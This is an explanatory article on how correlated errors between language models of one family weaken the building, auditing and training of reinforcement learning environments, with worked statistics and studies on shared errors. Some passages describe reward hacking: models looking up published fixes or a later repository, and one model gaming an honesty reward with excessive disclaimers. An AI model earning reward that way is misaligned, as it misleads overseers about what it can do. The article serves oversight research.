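# Correlated blind spots when one model family builds, audits and trains on its own environments

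## The three roles a model can play in its own training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a score, and training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it to teach language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write software, use websites and do office work. Each task needs a setting in which the model can act and a way to score what it does, which together are called a reinforcement learning environment. Engineers and hired experts write many environments by hand, but language models now write many others and also inspect environments for faults before another model trains in them. If one model, or several close relatives, writes the environments, inspects them and trains in them, the inspection may miss a mistake for the same reason that the mistake arose, and training may then reinforce it.

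### Environments, checkers and rewards

An environment consists of a task, the simulated surroundings in which a model attempts it, and the check that sets the reward. Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people at environment startups and AI developers for the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, give some examples. In one, the surroundings are a copy of the Airbnb website with realistic listings, the task is to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a given city on given dates, and the check verifies the answer. In another, the model has to fix a bug in a code repository so that a set of failing tests passes. Some people use the word "environment" for the surroundings alone.

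The checker decides the reward. Many papers call it a verifier, and Barber and Denain call it a grader. It can be an ordinary program, such as unit tests that run code and check that it behaves as expected, or another language model with a scoring rubric. Coding environments usually hold a few more files. The standard format that *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) adopts has a plain-language instruction, the machine setup, a reference solution to prove that the task is achievable, test scripts that record the reward, and a configuration file.

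A reward changes a model according to how it compares with the rewards for other attempts at the same task. *GLM-5* (2026), the GLM-5 Team's technical report on the language model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes one common scheme. The model in training makes K attempts, y₁ to y_K, at one task, and the checker gives each a reward r(yᵢ). Each attempt's weight in the update is r(yᵢ) − r̄, where r̄ is the average reward. If two of eight attempts pass and earn 1 while six fail and earn 0, the average is 0.25. Each success then has a weight of +0.75 and becomes more likely, and each failure has a weight of −0.25 and becomes less likely. If all eight earn the same reward, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The calculation uses only the reward, not what the writer of the instruction meant, so a wrong reward changes the model as much as a right one.

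Reward hacking is earning reward without doing the task as intended. A model asked to fix a bug may look up a published solution, or open a later version of the repository where the bug is already fixed. Both examples come from Barber and Denain, whose interviewees consistently ranked robustness against reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a less obvious case, in which Claude Mythos Preview gamed a reward for honesty during training by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Reward hacking does not require an intention to cheat. If the checker is mistaken, a model can earn full reward for the wrong work by producing what the checker accepts.

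### One environment, followed through

The builder writes an environment. The auditor looks for faults in it, before or during training. The policy is the model that trains in it. People can build or audit, and ordinary programs can do part of the auditing, but language models can fill all three roles.

In a hypothetical case, a developer gives the builder a page of documentation for a program that downloads files, and asks for a coding environment based on it. One line reads, "If a download fails, retry up to three times." Taken literally, this allows four requests, the original and three retries, but the builder takes it to mean three requests in all. It copies the line unchanged into the instruction and writes a reference solution with a loop that runs three times. Then it writes the tests. One simulates a server that fails twice and then answers; programs following either reading can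 pass this test. Another simulates a server that never answers, and requires the program to give up after exactly three requests.

The environment now looks sound. It runs, the reference solution passes every test, and an empty program fails. The auditor receives the instruction, the solution and the tests, and is asked to find anything the tests require that the instruction does not. If the auditor also takes "retry up to three times" to mean three requests, it will find no mismatch. It might also attempt the task itself, but its program would then send three requests and pass, which would look like further confirmation that the environment is sound.

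Suppose the policy makes eight attempts in training, and six programs mistakenly send three requests while two correctly send four. The six earn 1 and the two earn 0, for an average of 0.75. Subtracting that average from each reward gives every mistaken program a weight of +0.25 and every correct one a weight of −0.75, so the update pushes against a correct attempt three times as hard as it pushes towards a mistaken one. If all eight programs send three requests because the policy shares the misreading, the weights are zero. Training then doesn't correct the error, and the developer sees a perfect pass rate, which makes the task look easy. One retry loop would do little damage, but a habit of misreading could recur across hundreds of environments from the same builder and push the policy the same way each time.

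Several of the safeguards against bad tasks in real pipelines compare one piece of model-written work with another. In *Envs-FORGE* (2026), a single model rewrites the instruction, the reference solution and the tests together, and the environment enters the training pool only if the solution earns full reward under those tests. The download environment would pass this check. The agent in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, writes a solution and a verification function and, if they disagree, edits either one until the solution passes. This makes the two agree regardless of which was right at the start. *Agent-World* (2026) runs a solver agent on each task five times and keeps the task if the agent reaches a consistent answer at least twice. This removes tasks with unstable answers but keeps those the agent consistently misreads.

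Other designs make the tests less dependent on the solution. *LiteCoder-Terminal* warns that tests written after the reference solution can fit it too closely and reject other valid programs, and its pipeline has the agent challenge each test in several rounds before settling on it. The pipeline described in *GLM-5.3*, a documentation page from Z.ai (Zhipu's international brand), goes further and writes the checker without access to the reference solution. In the download case, this would stop the tests from copying the solution's loop. If the model misread the instruction by chance, a second reading will probably differ and expose the error. But if it nearly always reads the phrase that way, it will write the same test again even without seeing the solution.

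### What "same family" can mean

A model family is a group of models that share a developer and, to varying degrees, training data, architecture or an ancestor model. Studies define the term differently, and the definition matters because each of these shared traits is a different reason to expect the models to make the same errors.

A builder and an auditor are most closely related when they have the same weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. They then differ only in their prompts and in the randomness with which each picks its words. If the model is likely to choose "three requests" when it writes the test, it will be likely to choose it again when it reviews the test, unless the reviewing prompt changes the odds.

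A developer may also offer one model in several sizes, often trained on much the same data. Errors that come from the data are then likely to appear at every size, while errors that come from a small model's limited ability may disappear in a larger one. Using a larger model from the same family as the auditor can therefore help catch errors of ability, but may not help with errors that come from the shared data.

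Successive generations of a model can be closely related. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes the whole gain between them to later training, so both started with any errors in that base model. An older model can also shape its successor's training directly. For GLM-5, the developers used GLM-4.7 to sort mathematics and science problems and concentrated on those it rarely or never solved. If an older model also writes the environments, its misreadings can pass to the next generation through the rewards, even if the new model has a different base.

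There is less reason to expect correlated blind spots when two models share only a developer. They may still have the same data suppliers, filters and written guidelines for the people who rate answers, but with a new architecture and new data, their errors could differ considerably.

Models from different companies can share mistakes if they learned from the same teacher. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, and the student can pick up the teacher's mistakes along with its skills. Purchased environments can have a similar effect. Barber and Denain report that sellers offer environments either exclusively or to several developers at once, and that exclusivity costs roughly four to five times as much. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of the model's launch, Nathan Lambert adds that American data companies sell to Chinese developers, who may be buying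 many of the same environments as their American rivals, though he is very uncertain about the scale of that trade. If two unrelated developers bought the same faulty environment, it could teach both of their models the same error.

All of these are grounds for expecting correlated mistakes. How strong the correlation is in each case is a matter for measurement.

### How far developers already work this way

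The cost of environments gives developers a motive to have models write them. Barber and Denain's interviewees said a single task costs about $200 to $2,000, and Barber and Denain cite a cost of around $20,000 for a replica of a website. *AutoGym* (2026) argues that progress in training agents depends increasingly on the supply of environments and less on the learning algorithm, and calls generating environments with a language model a natural response.

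The GLM-5 report has the largest numbers, which need careful interpretation. GLM-5's developers built more than 10,000 verifiable software environments from thousands of code repositories in nine programming languages. They started with problem reports filed by people, paired with the code changes people had proposed in response. Language models helped filter the pairs and wrote the functions that interpret test output, and an automated pipeline worked out how to install and run each repository. A model's misreading can affect these tasks less than it could in the download example, because each task starts from a human request and a human fix.

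Models did much more of the work in building GLM-5's terminal environments, where an agent operates a computer through typed commands. A language model drafted the tasks, and a construction agent wrote each task's description, environment and tests. A refining agent then checked the result against human-written rubrics, which covered shortcuts to the reward among other things. This produced thousands of environments. In a parallel pipeline, a coding agent turned web pages into tasks, ran a validation script on its own output and revised each task until it passed. The developers describe this as a design in which the "constructing agent also serves as its own first-pass evaluator". They do not name the model behind this agent. It cannot safely be assumed to be a GLM model, since elsewhere in the same project they used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview to identify problems that stronger models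 could solve.

TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reported the launch of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. By then, the process covered more of the work. Z.ai describes pipelines that synthesise whole environments and, for some tasks, the reward signal too. Research agents collect patterns from real work and turn them into long tasks. Another agent attempts each task to confirm that it is solvable, and the developers search the records of these attempts for shortcuts to the reward, which they then close. Every checker must accept the reference solution and reject both an attempt that does nothing and the unsolved starting state. These tests are useful, but the download environment would pass all of them. Z.ai adds that the pipelines still need a meaningful amount of human work and that it wants to make them more autonomous. It does not say which models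 the agents use.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes the clearest documented case of a model helping to build its own training environments. An agent powered by DeepSeek-V3.2 set up one group of executable environments used to train DeepSeek-V3.2, although the builder was presumably an earlier version than the policy being trained. A synthesis agent produced another 1,827 environments, editing the solution and verification function for each until they agreed.

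Anthropic's account concerns the auditing role. The company reports that its monitoring tools grew from a few classifiers into a system that automatically checks every environment before and during a training run. People decided what to do about each flagged environment. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and it later froze changes for about a month and had every repaired environment recertified. Anthropic does not say which model or models carry out the review, or what share of environments language models write. Its account therefore shows that a leading developer automatically audits all its environments, but not whether the models that build and audit them are related.

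Research prototypes follow the same pattern. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), a language model writes each task along with a program that first confirms the task is executable and then supplies the reward conditions, so the same model-written code serves as both audit and checker. In *CrossEnv* (2026), a coding agent writes an environment's tools and is given its own failures to correct. Such checks help. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that only 48.6% of raw model-written tasks were feasible, and automatic repair raised that share considerably. However, running a task can show that it is infeasible but not that the model misread a requirement.

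Environments that people write are not a clean comparison either. One researcher told Barber and Denain that it is hard to make sure contractors are not "just using LLMs". A language model may have built some of the environments that a developer buys as human work, and the developer may not know which model. Neither Z.ai nor Anthropic says how many of its environments were built and audited by models from the same family.

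### The question to put to an auditor

Language models make mistakes when they write environments, and automated audits catch some of them. The main concern for the loop is whether the auditor misses the same faults that the builder makes. An auditor's miss rate on faults in general can differ from its miss rate on the faults that a particular builder leaves in its work. Suppose an auditor finds 90 of 100 faults that testers have planted in a set of environments. If the builder's own environments contain 20 faults, and 15 of them stem from interpretations that the auditor shares, the auditor may find only 5. The 90% detection rate is accurate for the planted faults but does not reliably predict how many of the builder's faults the auditor will find. A blind spot is a kind of fault that a model misses far more often than its average, and the danger comes from blind spots that the builder and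 auditor share.

If the two rates are close, using an auditor from the same family does little harm, and a developer can choose its auditor on ability and price. If the second rate is much higher, an audit within the family offers less protection than its test scores suggest, and repeating it may add little. To tell these cases apart, a study needs faults that builders made in their ordinary work and a standard of correctness from outside the family. In the download example, the builder, the auditor and most of the policy's attempts all treat three requests as correct.

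## Why a second check by a similar model catches less than expected

Suppose an auditor misses 14% of the faults in a set of environments, and the developer adds a second auditor of the same quality. If the second misses 14% of the faults the first missed, about 2% of all the faults escape both. That calculation holds only if those remaining faults are no harder than average for the second auditor to catch. Similar auditors tend to miss the same faults, so more than 2% escape.

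### The joint miss rate

Let a(x) be the chance that auditor A misses a particular fault x, and b(x) the chance that auditor B misses it. These are chances because a model may notice a fault on one run and overlook it on the next. If the auditors work separately and neither sees the other's notes, the chance that both miss x is a(x) × b(x). The joint miss rate is the average of this product over all faults, with common faults counting for more than rare ones. Writing E[ ] for that average:

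joint miss rate = E[a(x)b(x)] = E[a]E[b] + Cov(a, b)

E[a] and E[b] are the two auditors' overall miss rates, and their product is the 2% from the simple calculation. The covariance, Cov(a, b), is the average of (a(x) − E[a]) × (b(x) − E[b]). This expands to E[ab] − E[a]E[b], so adding the covariance to E[a]E[b] gives the joint miss rate, E[ab]. Faults that are harder than average for both auditors, or easier than average for both, increase the covariance, while faults that are hard for one and easy for the other reduce it.

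*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) derives this result for two ways of finding faults in a program, such as running tests and reading the code. It also covers running the same procedure twice. Then b(x) equals a(x), and the covariance becomes the variance of a(x), which measures how much the chance of a miss differs from fault to fault. A variance cannot be negative, so repeating a procedure never does better than if the two runs missed faults independently. It does equally well only if the procedure is equally likely to miss every fault.

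If a model's misses were pure chance, two copies of it would work as independent auditors. The misses of two unrelated models can still have a high covariance if some faults are hard for any model to see. Using two models from the same family adds to the covariance only when the family has difficulties of its own, and the developer can remove only that part by bringing in an auditor from another family.

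### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented to show how large the effect can be. Ordinary faults make up 90% of the total, and a model misses 5% of them. The other 10% are of a hidden kind, perhaps misreadings like the one in the download example, and the model misses 95% of those. Overall, it misses 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 14% of faults.

The table shows what happens to 1,000 faults checked first by auditor A, which has these miss rates, and then by auditor B. In one case, B misses 14% of each kind of fault, so its misses are unrelated to A's. In the other, B has the same blind spot as A.

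| | Ordinary faults | Hidden faults | All faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present at the start | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| A misses | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| A and an independent B both miss | 6.3 | 13.3 | 19.6 |
| A and a B with the same blind spot both miss | 2.25 | 90.25 | 92.5 |

Both versions of B miss 14% of faults, so a developer who tested them separately would see no difference. But 9.25% of faults escape both A and the similar B, nearly five times the 1.96% that escape both A and the independent B. The difference of 7.29 percentage points is the covariance. The similar B finds more of the ordinary faults than the independent B does, but it finds fewer than 5 of the 95 hidden faults that A missed.

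A shared blind spot matters even when hidden faults are rare. If they made up only 1% of faults, the model would miss 5.9% of all faults. Two auditors with that miss rate would jointly miss about 0.35% if their errors were independent, but 1.15% if they had the same blind spot, which is still more than three times as many.

The same arithmetic applies when the builder checks its own work before handing it over. Suppose the builder has the same miss rates as the auditor and repairs every fault it notices. Of 1,000 faults in its drafts, 140 remain, and 95 of those are hidden. A same-family auditor would have missed 14% of the faults in the drafts, but it misses 66% of those that remain (92.5 of 140), because the builder has already removed most of the faults the auditor is good at finding. If the builder removes only half of the ordinary faults and none of the hidden ones, the auditor misses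 21% of what remains.

Testers who planted ordinary and hidden faults in the same proportions as in the drafts would measure the 14%, not the 66%.

### Why agreement misleads

A developer does not normally know how many faults its environments contain, so it cannot fill in such a table. It can see which faults each auditor reports, and if the two lists are nearly the same, it may conclude that few faults remain.

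Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, can also estimate the total number of faults from what two auditors find. To count the fish in a lake, a researcher catches and tags n₁ of them, puts them back, and later catches n₂. If tagged fish are as likely as any others to be in the second catch, the share of tagged fish in that catch should match the share in the lake. The estimated total is then n₁ × n₂ / overlap, where the overlap is the number of fish caught both times. For auditors, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of faults each one finds, and the overlap is the number both find.

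This method of estimating the total number of faults works when the two auditors are independent. Each finds 860 of the 1,000 faults, and on average they have 739.6 in common, so the estimated total is 860 × 860 / 739.6 = 1,000. Together they find an average of 980.4 different faults, so the method correctly estimates that 19.6 remain undiscovered.

The two similar auditors also find 860 faults each, but 812.5 of these are found by both. The estimated total falls to 860 × 860 / 812.5, or about 910. Since the pair has found 907.5 different faults, the developer would conclude that about 3 remain, when 92.5 do.

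The error comes from treating the faults that A found as a fair sample of all faults. B finds 94.5% of them, and the formula is correct only if B also finds 94.5% of the faults that A missed, but B finds 34% of those. Whenever the covariance is positive, the method underestimates how many faults are left, and a stronger shared blind spot makes the two lists match more closely.

### Programs that failed together

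Software engineers met the same problem with N-version programming, a technique from the late 1970s in which several people or teams separately write versions of the same program. The versions run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that interest in the technique has revived because language models have made extra versions cheap. Its expected benefit depended on the versions failing independently. Some advocates went further and argued that a developer could run two versions on many test cases and accept any output on which they agreed, without working out the right answer. Researchers had judged outputs this way in two earlier experiments, so they could not have noticed an error that both versions made.

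Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for a small anti-missile program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each student so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th program, which had already been run on several million cases.

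The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of them. If failures had been independent, the individual failure rates that Knight and Leveson list would imply only about 127 joint failures, a tenth of the number observed. Their test statistic was 100.51, and anything above 2.33 would have rejected independence at the 99% level. One program from Virginia failed on 323 cases, and one from Irvine failed on all of the same cases, although the Irvine program failed on fewer than one case in a thousand overall.

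Some of the shared faults were mistakes that a capable programmer could easily make. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically equivalent but can give a different answer when a computer rounds. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two arrangements. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused any of these faults. The shared faults in their preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher cannot explain them.

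About half of the 45 faults the researchers found involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They also suggest that compilers and tests catch one-off slips more easily, so shared misunderstandings make up more of the faults that remain. The second explanation matches the example of the builder that removes the faults it can see.

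Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how programmers who never communicate can write programs that fail on the same inputs. They let θ(x) be the proportion of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input x. The programs of two randomly chosen programmers both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this probability equals the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of θ. The algebra is the same as for a repeated audit, with inputs in place of faults. Failures are independent only if θ is the same for every input, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

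They illustrate this with two similar coins. Under one condition each coin has a 0.4 chance of landing tails, and under another a 0.6 chance. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 for independent coins. The coins land tails together more often because they share the condition, even though neither affects the other.

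In a system that has to be extremely reliable, the gap can be much larger. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a case in which the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. A designer who assumed that programs fail independently would use 5 versions to bring the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, but under their model it takes 17. The 17 is only an illustration, because nobody had measured how difficulty varied across inputs and they had to choose the distribution. Their model also implies that adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong on an input that more than half of all programmers would get wrong. If most AI models read "retry up to three times" as three requests, a vote among more of them would be more likely to confirm the mistake.

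### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized Knight and Leveson's result for several years. Knight and Leveson quote their objections and answer them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics said their own experiments had given different results. In one, six teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages, and among the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson answer that counting identical faults does not test independence. Many of the faults behind the joint failures in their own programs looked unrelated and sat in different parts of the code, yet they caused failures on the same inputs. Two auditing models can likewise miss the same fault for different reasons, and the fault still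 gets through. In the flight-control experiment, later testing found five more faults, two of them an identical pair. These numbers are small, but they fit the idea that shared faults are more likely to survive testing.

The critics also blamed casual programming by the students, an acceptance test that was too short, and a task too small to allow much variety. Knight and Leveson reply that their programs had low failure rates, well below those published for the UCLA experiments. They add that the students had tested their programs before the acceptance test, and that their short specification left more room for variety than the UCLA one, which ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms. They doubt that more careful testing would remove shared faults, because the people who write tests are likely to make the same mistakes as the people who write programs. They cite a study of eight program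 versions by Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind joint failures.

The best answer to the critics is a repetition of the test led by NASA. Programmers at four universities wrote 20 programs, using a method close to the one at UCLA, and the researchers ran them on 921,000 inputs. According to Knight and Leveson, the group, which included one of their critics, also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently. That makes it hard to blame the result on careless students. It is less certain how far the result extends to large programs or professional programmers, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one program they studied. They claimed only that calculations based on independence could overstate the benefit of N-version programming, not that the technique was useless.

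Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modelling software design diversity* that Airbus used separately written software in several aircraft, while Boeing decided against it for the 777. Boeing reasoned that keeping the teams apart would restrict the communication between software and system engineers that helps guard against misunderstood requirements. A developer that isolates its auditor from its builder faces a similar trade-off, because the auditor may not have enough information to tell what a task was meant to require.

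Testing whether failures are independent is easier for auditors than for aircraft software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot establish independence at the extreme levels of reliability that such software needs. The auditors' joint miss rates in the worked example are a few per cent, so a few hundred known faults from builders' ordinary work would be enough to tell a rate of 2% from one of 9%.

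### When different methods do better than independence

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all programmers came from one population and that they found the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption and allowed the versions to come from different development methods. An input that is hard under one method may then be easy under another. The variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula becomes a covariance, which can be negative. When it is, the versions fail together less often than independent ones would.

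Littlewood and his colleagues later conceded that this might be unlikely in practice for separately written programs. They thought it more plausible for fault-finding, and supported this with data from an experiment on railway-signalling software. In the experiment, 27 students looked for faults by reading code and 36 by running tests. The two programs each contained eight planted faults the experimenters had copied from real projects. The students did not work in pairs, so Littlewood and his colleagues calculated the joint miss rates from the share of each group that missed each fault.

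| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One code reader misses | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One tester misses | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Reader and tester both miss, assuming independence | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| Reader and tester both miss, from the data | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| Two code readers both miss | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers both miss | 28.2% | 32.9% |

In Program 2 the covariance was negative. Testers nearly always missed one fault that most readers found, and readers usually missed another that most testers found. In Program 1 the covariance was slightly positive, but a reader and a tester together still did better than two readers, even though readers were the stronger group. Each program had only eight faults, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they show that the covariance between the same two methods can change sign from one program to another.

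Four of the 16 faults concerned labels that describe a train's route. Before the experiment, the researchers had seen professional engineers make mistakes both when writing these labels and when independently checking labels written by others. In the experiment, people who read the code missed 70% of the label faults, while testers, who ran the program, missed 29%. On the other 12 faults, readers missed 33% and testers 55%. Reading therefore worked worse on the kind of fault that engineers also tended to overlook when they checked each other's work.

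Grouping faults by kind understates how often two readers miss the same fault. If all label faults had been equally hard to find, and all other faults had too, two readers would both have missed 20.7% of the faults across both programs. Calculated from the miss rates for individual faults, the figure is 24.4%, because some faults within each kind were harder than others. The worked example also treats faults of the same kind as equally hard. If their difficulty varied, similar auditors would jointly miss more than 9.25%.

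Littlewood and colleagues also proved that if applying one method twice would leave as many faults as applying the other twice, using each method once is better than using either twice. This holds even when the covariance is positive, as long as the faults that are hard for one method are not exactly those that are hard for the other. But when one method is much weaker, using the stronger one twice may leave fewer faults than using each once.

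## How often different language models make the same mistakes

Most of the evidence on whether language models share blind spots comes from exam questions. Public leaderboards record many models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions, so researchers can count how often two models choose the same wrong option. This matters for auditing because an auditor usually misses a builder's misreading only if it makes the same one. In the download example, an auditor that took "retry up to three times" to mean two requests would also be wrong, but its reading would conflict with the tests and expose a problem.

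### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) has the largest count of how often different models make the same mistakes. For each pair of models, it measures how often the two chose the same option on questions that both got wrong. It uses answers from two leaderboards. One, run by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The other, Stanford's Helm, had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options.

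When two models on Helm both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random picks. Nearly every pair matched more often than random picks would. Some matches have an obvious cause, such as the 97% between two of Meta's Llama models, one of which was probably built on a close relative of the other. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 matched on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A developer who picked one to audit the other because they came from different companies would have gained almost nothing.

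In a third test, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations themselves. They counted the difference between a model's rating and the human rating as the model's error. For two average models from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from the human ratings, since an odd human rating makes every model appear to err in the same direction.

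A regression then estimated how much each trait of a pair adds to its agreement on errors when the other traits stay the same.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Two average, unrelated models | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

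On HELM, two accurate models from different companies agreed on more of their errors than two average models from the same company. On Hugging Face, whether two models came from the same family mattered more than how accurate they were.

The effect of accuracy also depends on how agreement is measured. Kim and colleagues repeated the regression on questions that at least one of the two models got wrong. On Hugging Face, a model's own accuracy then had no effect, but the combination of the two accuracies did. It added 2.3 points for two strong models and the same for two equally weak ones, so models of similar ability agreed more, whether strong or weak. On Helm, strong pairs still agreed more than weak ones.

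To see how shared errors affect grading, the researchers made one model the judge and used its answers as the answer key for the others. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and the model it grades is right on 60. Of the judge's 20 errors, the model gets 4 right and 16 wrong, and on 60% of those 16 it gives the same wrong answer as the judge. The judge then counts 56 shared correct answers and 9.6 shared mistakes as correct, so the model scores 65.6% instead of 60%. Judges in the study overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underrated stronger models, because a judge marks a right answer wrong when its own answer is wrong. An auditor that checks an environment by solving the task has the same weakness.

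The researchers also simulated hiring, with each firm interviewing the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. With randomly chosen models, around 20% got none, although some of those applicants may have been a poor fit. But when firms competed for applicants, they hired best with the latest model from each AI company. Those models made more similar errors than randomly chosen ones, but they were more accurate. A developer choosing an auditor faces the same trade-off, since a stronger model with some shared errors may catch more faults than a weaker one with fewer.

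### A measure that allows for accuracy

Two models that are each right on 90% of questions must often agree, even if they have nothing in common. To remove this effect, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

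Observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer. For each question, the probabilities that the two models assign to each option are multiplied together, and the products are added up. These sums are then averaged over all questions. If only the final answers are known, observed agreement is the share of questions on which the two models' answers match.

Chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show. If p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and each question has n options, then:

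chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (n − 1)

The first term covers questions that both models get right. The second covers questions that both get wrong, on the assumption that each model picks among the wrong options at random. CAPA is 0 when two models agree as often as unrelated models would, negative when they agree less often, and 1 when they always agree with full confidence.

The invented figures below show the effect of the correction for two pairs of models on 100 questions with four options each.

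| | Strong pair | Weak pair |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's accuracy | 90% | 50% |
| Both right | 83 | 35 |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 2 | 25 |
| Observed agreement | 85% | 60% |
| Chance agreement | 81.3% | 33.3% |
| CAPA | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The strong pair agrees more often, mostly because both models are usually right. The weak pair has twice the CAPA because its agreement exceeds what accuracy alone would produce by a much larger margin.

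### Judges, students and capability

Goel and colleagues first used CAPA to study judges. Nine models marked written answers from 39 models as right or wrong without seeing the correct answer, and the researchers calculated CAPA from multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. After the researchers controlled for the graded model's accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the Qwen model 41%.

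In their second experiment, a small model learned a task from correct answers, then labelled new examples to train a larger model. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, this training raised the larger models' accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the 79.2% of the small models that taught them. The larger models improved more on tasks where the two models' errors were less alike. The correlation between CAPA, which measures this similarity, and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the gap in accuracy. When a teacher and student already make the same mistakes, the teacher's labels contain less that the student doesn't know.

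The third result is that more accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks they used, and in all 14 subjects of one of them, MMLU-Pro. The researchers warn that as mistakes become harder for people to find, developers will rely more on AI to check AI, while the checkers' mistakes become more alike.

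### Where the shared errors come from

Models from different companies may make the same mistakes because they were trained on overlapping web text, learned from the same teacher model or have similar architectures. Similar post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, may also lead to shared errors.

Post-training is the best-supported explanation for why different models make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models were more similar, and that this trend was steeper among models trained to follow instructions than among base models, which have not had this training. The similarity score (CAPA) was 0.04 between the base versions of Falcon3 7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.17 between the instruction-trained versions. The researchers suggest that developers may be using similar instruction data, but did not test this.

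The evidence on architecture is less clear. Falcon3 also has a version with a different architecture, Mamba. The two Falcon base models were more similar to each other than either was to Llama, and the researchers concluded that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. But the Mamba version was less similar to Llama than the transformer version was, both before instruction training (0.02 against 0.04) and after it (0.07 against 0.17), so architecture may have some effect too. The 7.6 points that a shared architecture added in the Hugging Face regression may come from shared weights instead, because many models on that leaderboard are fine-tuned versions of another model.

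Neither study isolates the effect of shared web text or a common teacher model. The capability analysis compared only models from different developers, which excludes the effect of a company distilling its own models, but two companies could still have learned from the same third model. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different data or with different teachers.

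Models from different families often make similar mistakes. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) grouped models by the questions they failed together and found dependence that shared architecture or descent did not fully explain. An auditor's developer or model family may therefore be a poor guide to whether it will make different mistakes from the model it audits.

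### Other explanations for the same pattern

Two models with nothing in common can still choose the same wrong answer, because some questions have one wrong option that almost anyone would find tempting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because it was attractive. CAPA doesn't correct for this, because it is calculated as if models picked among wrong options at random. If two models with 50% accuracy make their errors independently, but every question has a single wrong option that draws all the mistakes, they agree on 50% of questions and their CAPA is 0.25 instead of 0.

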